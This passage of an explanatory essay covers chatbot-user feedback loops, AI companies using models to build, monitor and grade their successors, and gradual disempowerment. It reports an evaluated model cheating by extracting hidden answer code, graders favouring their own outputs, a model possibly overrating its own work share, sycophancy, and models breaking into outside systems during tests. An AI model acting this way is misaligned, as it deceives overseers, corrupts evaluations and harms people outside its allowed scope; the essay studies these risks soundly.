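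The theorem does not establish how far from the truth the beliefs end up, and the error may be tiny. For the last row of the table, a rough calculation from the model's equations gives a typical final error of about a twentieth of the error in a single count. If one count is usually off by two days, the gardeners would settle on an answer that was off by two or three hours. A gardener working alone would need to count several hundred beans to be as accurate.

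Worse, the gardeners in the group would stop learning. Their estimate would stay the same however many beans they planted, while the solitary gardener's would keep improving. If the first few weeks had been unusually cold, everyone's early counts would be too high, and the chatbot would preserve an error that later counts should have corrected.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The result depends on people never correcting for the feedback loop. A gardener who knew how much of the chatbot's answer came from her own reports could subtract that part. People often fail to make such corrections, and language models can fail too. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models reports labeled as new observations or repeats of old ones. After eight repeats, a version of Qwen3-4B with ordinary training had shifted its estimate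 by an average of one unit of log-odds, enough to move an estimate of 50 percent to 73 percent. For a version trained to distinguish repeats from new evidence, the shift was only enough to move 50 percent to about 52 percent, and that version still responded to new observations.

A claim can be discounted when someone records where it came from. But a gardener who writes "10 days" on a forum rarely adds that she got the figure partly from last year's chatbot.

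Knowing about a chatbot's bias may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models one user talking to a chatbot that tends to agree with them. Even a perfectly rational simulated user could become dangerously confident in an outlandish belief, including when the chatbot made no false claims or when the user knew it might be sycophantic. Agreement may also make people trust a chatbot more, which would increase λ2. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers increased users' trust in a chatbot and their preference for it. If people rate such answers highly, a company that trains its chatbot on those ratings will make it more sycophantic.

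Letting the gardeners talk to each other would not necessarily help. In Qiu and colleagues' model, lock-in becomes easier if people also trust each other's reported beliefs, because evidence has more ways to return. It would help if the gardeners compared their actual counts, or if listening to neighbours made them rely less on the chatbot.

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a different model, in which people do talk to each other. Each person starts with one piece of evidence and gets no more. They then repeatedly average their neighbours' beliefs with the output of an AI system that learns from everyone's beliefs. The paper compares the consensus they reach with the average of all the original evidence, which is the best estimate anyone could make.

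Without AI, a large and close-knit group already has too much influence, because its members keep hearing their own views from each other. An AI system that gives more weight to a minority can correct this, but only if its designers know enough about who listens to whom and who uses the system. Some sets of training weights reliably improve on having no AI across a range of plausible societies, but only if the system updates slowly enough. Separate systems that each learn from people who know about one topic improve learning even if they update quickly, because an error about one topic does not spread to beliefs about another. In this model, unlike in the lock-in hypothesis, a chatbot can leave people better informed, depending on how its makers build and update it.

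Qiu and colleagues also leave out fact-checking and other sources of knowledge that do not depend on users' beliefs. Their gardeners plant a new bean every week, which gives them one check, but above the threshold they come to ignore the result. Real gardeners would probably notice if the chatbot kept saying 12 days and their beans kept sprouting after 9. People have fewer chances to notice an error about a distant war or the long-term effects of a tax, and moral questions may have no agreed test.

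The size of the group may matter most. With both weights at 0.05, 400 people are enough to reach the threshold, and a million would put the product at 2,500. This assumes that each person's report keeps the same weight however many others there are. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. For example, a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If each person's weight fell in proportion to the number of people, group size would no longer matter. If all 100 reports together counted as much as one fully trusted report, (N − 1)λ1 would equal 1, and lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues do not estimate either weight for a real chatbot, so we can't tell from the threshold whether today's systems are above it.

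### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which beliefs were sentences instead of numbers. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people, came from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. In each round, the authority received the group's beliefs and stated one of its own, and the simulated people then updated theirs. Another model placed every belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

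On all four topics, beliefs converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. On whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, the average belief went from near 0.5 to near 0.9 over 200 rounds. Qiu and colleagues report similar convergence across eight runs.

The instructions make this result less surprising. They described the authority as having expertise, limited each belief to fewer than ten words, and required the simulated people to take an "unambiguous stance" and never say that an issue was complex. A group that keeps consulting one authority has little reason to stay divided when moderate positions are discouraged and no new evidence comes in. The simulation illustrates how lock-in might develop, but it provides little evidence of how likely lock-in is among people who can say they aren't sure.

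### Real ChatGPT conversations

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated requests, then used a language model to list the concepts in the rest. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

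They arranged all the concepts in a tree T, with specific ones such as "prenatal checkup" at the tips and broader groups nearer the root. To measure how varied a set of messages was, they calculated

diversity = 1 − log(average of |T| / |T_uv|) / log|T|

Here u and v are two concepts drawn at random from the messages, |T_uv| is the size of the smallest branch that contains both, and |T| is the size of the whole tree. Diversity ranges from 0 if the concepts are identical to 1 if they are unrelated. In a tree of a million concepts, it is 0.5 if the smallest branch containing a typical pair has 1,000 concepts.

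If the loop reduces diversity, users' messages should become less varied over time, and the trend should bend downwards when the site switches to a new version of the model. Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell in both groups. They had enough data to examine three switches to new versions, and the trend in value-related concepts bent downwards at each one. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, the result depended on the measure, and diversity appeared to rise under one alternative measure.

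A separate analysis of the most active 1 percent of users adjusted for differences such as language and conversation length. On all six measures, these users' diversity was lower after new versions than the earlier trend predicted. Only two of the six results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

Several other explanations are possible. People who found the chatbot repetitive may have left, and others with different interests may have joined. The analysis of active users reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because the same people may use a new version for different tasks. The GPT-4 data also have a gap of about four months. Qiu and colleagues say they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". They suggest some of the increases may have come from users discovering more things to do with the chatbot. In an exploratory analysis,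 diversity tended to rise with use among light users and fall among heavy ones.

Even a real fall in diversity would not show that people had come to believe the same things. Someone who asks twenty questions about abortion uses a narrow set of concepts, but may be less certain of her view afterward. The analysis also assumes that each new version had learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced, but it does not trace any conversation into a later model's training. All the versions it covers date from 2023 or early 2024.

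### From people to AI and back again

Experiments offer better evidence that AI can strengthen a bias and pass it back to people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people a series of twelve-face groups, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each group were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65 percent of new groups as more sad.

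The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers did not reliably match the faces. When a network can find little pattern in its training data, it makes fewer errors by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on answers they had made up. When nearly all the answers were correct and 53 percent were "more sad", the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When the answers were random but had the same split, it classified every group as more sad.

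A second set of 50 people then did the task with the network's help. They gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. Before using the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. With it, 56.3 percent of their first answers were "more sad", rising to 61.4 percent by the last of six blocks. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answers for the same faces, so they had learned its bias rather than copied it.

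Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment using people's answers instead of the network's. In two further versions, they misled participants about who had answered.

| Who answered | Who participants thought had answered | Switched after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | A person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
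| People | A person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Participants switched their answers much more often when they thought they were disagreeing with an AI system, whether or not they were. They learned the most bias when the answers they saw both came from the network and were labeled as AI.

Other experiments in the study found similar effects. In one, people saw images of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and 85 percent of the images showed white men. Before and after seeing the images, participants were asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32 percent of the time before and 38 percent of the time afterwards. The share did not rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

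Accurate AI improved people's own judgments. When people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised their own estimates by only about 2 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures, both influenced them equally. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, recommendations that challenged gender stereotypes reversed people's stereotyped choices, so AI can also counteract a bias.

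Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but their experiments cover only one cycle of the feedback loop. They never retrained the network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so they did not test whether the bias would grow again. They also note that it is unclear how long the learned bias lasts.

### Writing with a biased assistant

AI can also influence people's opinions while it helps them write, and their writing may later become training data. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) first showed the effect in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, with 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) later tested it on more contested subjects in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Their two experiments had 2,582 participants, some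 of whom wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, and the study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

People's views moved towards the assistant's position, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, and reports that even people who did not accept the suggested text shifted. Most participants did not notice the bias. Warning them about it before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, and the suggestions had more effect than giving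 people arguments to read.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) suggests why, based on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. People writing with an assistant did much of their work by reading its suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, which left less room to develop their own ideas. They still felt in full control because they could edit anything. A person who sits down to work out what she thinks about the death penalty may end up deciding whether the next suggested sentence is acceptable, and she can do this carefully every time without returning to her original question.

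The researchers deliberately made these assistants biased, and an ordinary assistant may have weaker or less consistent opinions. They also measured people's views soon after the writing task and did not train a new model on the texts. But the texts show how a feedback loop could start. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant in the 2023 experiment were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph that agreed with it. A company that collected such paragraphs as training data could mistake one assistant's opinion for the independent views of hundreds of people.

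### How this differs from model collapse

Lock-in differs from model collapse, in which models get worse because developers train them on text or images that other models produced. Model collapse could happen on a server with no users, if each model's output became the training data for the next. In the lock-in hypothesis, a chatbot's output affects later versions by changing what its users believe, and their opinions could grow more alike even if the chatbot wrote better with every version.

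Developers can reduce the risk of model collapse by keeping enough human writing in the training data, but this does much less to prevent lock-in. Writing from before people used chatbots would help, but it contains nothing about recent events.

People might also stop producing knowledge because a chatbot already answers their questions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines this hypothesis. The gardeners would stop planting test beans, and the chatbot's answers would eventually get worse because nobody supplied new counts. Knowledge collapses in this way only if people sharply cut their own efforts, which professional norms or curiosity could prevent. Lock-in, by contrast, could occur even if every gardener kept counting.

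The experiments show that AI can influence people's judgments and that a model can absorb and exaggerate people's biases. To find out whether the two effects build on each other, researchers would have to retrain a model on the people it had influenced and then test it on new people. Glickman and Sharot's task would be an easy place to start because the correct answers are known. An AI company could run a more realistic test by training one version of a chatbot on ratings from its regular users and another on ratings from similar people who had never used it. If the first version's answers were closer to the original chatbot's opinions, the company could give each version to new users and compare how far their views moved.

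## AI companies that use their models to evaluate and improve their models

In the lock-in hypothesis, a chatbot influences its successor through the beliefs of its users. A model can also influence its successor much more directly, because staff at AI companies use the current model to build and test the new one. Decisions about training and release then depend partly on code, grades and measurements that a model produced.

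### From one model to the next

Suppose a company wants its next model to flatter users less. An engineer asks the current model for ideas, picks one and has the model write the training code. The new model then gives 10,000 test answers, far too many for people to read, so the current model grades each one for flattery and turns the grades into a chart. The managers who decide whether to release the new model see the chart and perhaps twenty sample answers. They will probably ask whether the flattery score is low enough, but they may not ask whether the grader counted silence about an obvious flaw in someone's business plan as flattery.

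Anthropic already does much of this routinely. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents at a time were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

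Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People see roughly one in every one to two million transcripts through this process. That may be a sensible use of their time, but they will learn of a new kind of problem this way only if the automated systems rank it among the most urgent.

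### Claude's rating of its own share of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of its research AI performs. Its index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises; Anthropic says Claude "leads" work at this level. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5.

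The ratings come from internal work records, including Slack messages, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models made them. Claude could have misjudged some tasks, because the line between close direction and supervision is blurry and in August most of the work was just below it. If Claude had wrongly moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4, the true share that it led would be about 19 percent instead of 26. The records may also overstate AI's share of the work, because an agent logs everything it does, while a researcher who spends a morning deciding which experiment to run may leave one line in Slack. Claude may also rate its own contribution too generously.

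The rise is more believable than the exact level, though, because a constant bias cannot explain a rise. A rater that was always too generous would also have inflated February's figure, which was below 1 percent. To produce the rise, the error would have to have grown, perhaps because different versions of Claude rated different months or because agents began to leave fuller records.

People could check the ratings by scoring a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's scores. But scores from the staff who did the work would also be imperfect. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers an earlier Anthropic risk report and points to research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of staff. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster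 when it had made them 19 percent slower.

METR also carried out the main outside check on the pace of Anthropic's research. It studied internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR thought AI was responsible for much of the acceleration, but warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade. METR's findings support the view that Claude's contribution has grown, but they cannot confirm that Claude led 26 percent of the work, because METR was measuring the speed of progress.

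According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outsiders cannot fully check METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made checking harder but said that publishing the details could help other companies go faster. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators to monitor metrics such as the index.

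Measurements like these are relevant to a company's safety decisions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Automated researchers with ten targets

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can do safety research. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models that already contribute to their successors could also help align them, meaning make them behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, took this further in August. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small open models:

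- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak"
- obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a proxy for what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the results so far, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. It then trained the small model for about half an hour and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

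share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. This can change which method ranks first. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero, so it would rank below a method that closes 30 percent on all three.

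For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours and covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers 20 percent. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. In a fairer test of whether humans or agents should set the direction, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well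 as 30 in which the agents chose their own.

People still decided what counted as a fault or a success. Chen and colleagues picked the ten faults because researchers had studied them widely and a deployed model could plausibly show them. They inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it, and they set the rule for rejecting methods that damaged a model's other abilities.

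That rule was lenient. Anthropic says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but scores on a test of following exact instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed because the test had only 200 questions, too few to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the rule excludes a collapse in abilities but does not certify that they are unchanged. Any one of the falls could be chance, but falls for all ten methods suggest that the fixes did weaken the models' ability to follow exact instructions.

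### Graders that favour their own kind

In this study, Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents, approved their code and confirmed suspected cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The cheating checks caught 39 of the 1,601 methods, though this count includes only cheating that Claude recognised. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

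An AI model may favour its own writing when it grades. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared AI graders with human ones and found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, while an early Claude model gave its own answers a win rate about 25 percent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers had too little data to be sure of the bias. In 2025, Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically overrated their own outputs and those of related models. The same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

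A model that gives its own work high marks can deserve them. A capable model, for example, may grade its mathematics answers highly because it is right more often. A fair test of whether a model favors its own work therefore needs human judgments or questions with known answers.

Favouritism towards Claude's style probably did little to distort Chen and colleagues' main results. The models under test came from other developers, the agents could not train them on Claude's answers, and some benchmarks used fixed rules instead of an AI grader. Shared blind spots are a more serious possibility. If Claude does not treat an evasive answer as deceptive, an agent may leave the behaviour in place and a Claude judge may pass it. To catch this, human reviewers would have to read some of the answers that Claude passed as well as those it flagged.

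### Three time horizons for one model

Human evaluators also face difficult scoring choices. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

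The result depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three without cheating, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 percent if the cheating attempts count as failures, 60 percent if the evaluator discards them, and 80 percent if they count as successes. The horizon is below 16 hours under the first rule and above 16 hours under the other two.

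Each rule measures something somewhat different. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model did the work as asked, which an employer would want to know. But this rule may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest estimate put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest was nearly seven working weeks.

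METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Readers could see the disagreement because METR published all three numbers. If a company's automated grader had applied only one of the rules, a manager might have seen only the 11.3-hour estimate or only the 270-hour one.

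### What later models inherit

AI companies write standards for how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. According to one argument, standards written for today's models will carry over to later ones by default. Staff turn a standard into training examples, tests and instructions for graders. The current model then helps write new examples and grade the next model by the same instructions, and the next model passes the same tests. Keeping the standard takes no extra work, while changing it means revising the examples, tests and instructions.

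Suppose a company tells its chatbot to check with the user whenever a request is unclear, which is sensible in a conversation. A later model may run overnight, when nobody is awake to answer, but graders with the old instructions will still reward it for stopping to ask. The company may never have decided that a model running overnight should stop.

Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that one model can pass a standard on to another. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual safety training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65 percent on an audit of ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The agents also tended to reuse established methods. In the main study, 98 percent of their methods for sycophancy followed the approach of a single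 2023 paper.

People wrote the standard in this experiment, and people can rewrite it. The prediction that it will be inherited by default applies only if nobody does. Further training on other tasks could also erase a standard by accident, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive it.

### Whether companies ask different safety questions

A model's conduct can change the questions a company asks. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, and its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment that severe. Anthropic responded as a company should, by adding tests for this kind of failure, including a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted systems.

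AI-written analyses, grades or proposals may have led a company to stop asking a safety question, but this remains conjecture. One plausible cause is the low cost of automated research. Chen and colleagues put an automated researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people, but an automated researcher needs a benchmark score to try to raise. A safety team could therefore make rapid progress on sycophancy while giving little attention to a fault that nobody has learned to measure, and managers could come to judge safety by the benchmarks where scores are improving. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare faults as a weakness of the approach. Automation might equally free human researchers to work on those faults.

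Public information is not enough to tell which is happening. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work, and whether oversight keeps pace. Anthropic has released one relevant figure, that safety took about 6 percent of its AI research computing in a week in July, or 12 percent of the computing for work driven by AI. But a company could keep that share constant while its researchers dropped one safety question after another. It would be more informative if companies published dated lists of the tests they considered before each release, with who or what proposed each test and why staff dropped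 the ones they did.

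## The argument that such loops could end in catastrophe

An AI company that drops a safety question can return to it later, as long as someone there remembers it and has the authority to raise it. Some researchers think whole societies could lose the ability to reconsider. Under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people might hand over so many decisions to AI, each for a sensible reason, that they could no longer steer the economy or the state, or take the decisions back. Unlike most accounts of AI catastrophe, this one does not require an AI to seize power suddenly.

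### Steering by what people can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his example, a campaign can learn by trial and error which message persuades a voter to support its candidate, but it can't learn that way whether the candidate would help create the society the voter wants, because nobody can measure that in a week. He argues that AI lets organisations search through far more strategies, and that this helps most with easily measured goals, which institutions already favour.

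A police force, for example, might aim to reduce complaints and make the public feel safer. At first it would do both by preventing crime. As it keeps looking for ways to improve these measures, it may find that hiding failures and suppressing complaints works better. Christiano expects people to notice such problems for a while and choose better proxies. Eventually society becomes too complex for people to fix the problems by themselves, so they also use AI for that, and that AI pursues something measurable too. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people would be getting richer and their loss of control would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

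The post also describes a more sudden failure, in which training produces AI systems that seek influence for themselves. They behave helpfully until a war or disaster makes many of them fail together, and people cannot recover. The hypothetical housing office's list does not seek influence, so it is closer to the slower failure involving measurable goals.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues coined the term "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. They argue that institutions have served people partly because institutions needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that could raise revenue and keep order without its citizens would have less reason to listen to them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how people could lose influence in three areas. AI would replace workers and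 economic decision-makers, AI-generated content would change how culture develops, and an AI-run state could be effective while giving citizens no way to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think a permanent, global loss of influence could even end in human extinction, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish.

### Five premises

Neither work is mainly about scores, summaries and drafts in decision files. To get from such a file to a catastrophe, the argument needs roughly five premises:

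1. AI outputs come to fix which options and questions reach the people who decide.
2. Those people do not correct this, even when a lot is at stake.
3. The effects are correlated across institutions, because the institutions use similar models.
4. The skills and records that people would need to notice the change and reverse it decay.
5. The resulting loss of influence is vast and lasting.

If each of the five premises has a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 17 percent. The evidence is also uneven. Experiments and case studies support parts of the claims about options, correction and shared errors. The little evidence that skills decay comes from individuals rather than institutions. The claim that the loss would be vast and lasting is an extrapolation.

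### Who sets the options

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of people who get their way whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would cost it this power. In a committee of three that decides by majority, any two members form a minimal decisive coalition.

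Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who is in them. They describe three ways in which AI could reduce human power:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer people have a role in the decision.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power of their own.
- **Agenda control:** AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide.

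If a council replaces one of three committee members with an AI system, two of the three possible two-member majorities will include it. If the council replaces a second member, the two systems can outvote the remaining person. Anyone who looked at a list of members would notice both changes, but the list wouldn't show whether AI controlled the agenda. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of these three forms of influence, since people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded.

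Suppose three councillors must choose between a clinic (A), a library (B) and housing (C) for an empty site. From most to least preferred, Ana ranks them A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. A majority therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so each option would lose a vote against one of the others. The councillors use software to prepare the agenda. It can choose which two options they vote on first, before the winner faces the third, or it can leave an option out.

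| What the software does | First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts A and B first | A beats B | C beats A | Housing |
| Puts B and C first | B beats C | A beats B | Clinic |
| Puts C and A first | C beats A | B beats C | Library |
| Leaves out C | A beats B | None | Clinic |
| Leaves out A | B beats C | None | Library |
| Leaves out B | C beats A | None | Housing |

The councillors vote honestly every time, yet any option can win, depending on the order of the votes. The order would still determine the winner if they voted tactically. If A and B come first, Ana sees that A would then lose to C, which she likes least, so she votes for B, the library, and it wins. Under either of the other orders, a different option wins. When the software leaves out housing, the council still has three human members and any two still form a majority, but no majority can choose housing.

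The mathematics is old, and people have used it on real committees. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a flying club's vote on which aircraft to have in its fleet. The researchers were members with their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that a person can apparently control a group's decision through the agenda alone in some circumstances, but they did not know how wide a range. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) points out that the effect was clear in experiments where committee members could hardly talk to each other. If Ben and Cara talk over coffee, they may discover that they both prefer housing to the clinic and agree to vote for housing.

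Voting cycles are also rare in practice. When one option would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, it wins whatever order the options are voted on, as long as people vote honestly. But it can't win if it is left off the list, so an incomplete list is a more serious risk than a badly ordered one.

Studies of AI provide some evidence for this premise. In Anthropic's trial with the farming cooperative, a coin flip decided which agent each analyst worked with, and that assignment determined most of the choices about what to measure. But somebody has always set the agenda, and a tired clerk may list fewer options than a language model would. The argument holds only if AI leaves people with a narrower or more slanted set of options than they had before, and nobody has measured whether it generally does.

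### Whether high stakes keep people checking

People may tolerate a slanted agenda even when they can see who controls it. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy report a laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a series of proposals in an order chosen by a chair. Chairs chose orders that favoured themselves, and members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did. Inspectors might similarly tolerate an incomplete list because it saves them two hours a day.

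War should be a hard test for the premise, because the person who approves a recommendation knows that a wrong one can kill someone. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

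The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants, and described the system as a database that helped analysts compare intelligence sources. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how many strikes followed this pattern. If their account is right, the person approving a strike asked only whether the target was male, and no longer whether the target was a militant. But the officers also said that the army had approved using these lists without requiring them to examine the reasons for each recommendation. Their superiors therefore decided how much checking to require, and could have required more.

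Experiments have had mixed results. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, had people play the role of a drone operator who must decide whether to fire. The participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, chose, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they changed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. They had good reason to feel unsure after seeing the images so briefly, but a real operator may be working from a blurred picture too. But the West Point cadets who classified aircraft seldom followed wrong advice in the easier trials.

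The drone and aircraft tasks differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that military training explains the gap. Still, high stakes alone do not seem to make people check. How much time people have and what their superiors ask for probably matter at least as much, and an institution controls what superiors ask for and sometimes how much time is available.

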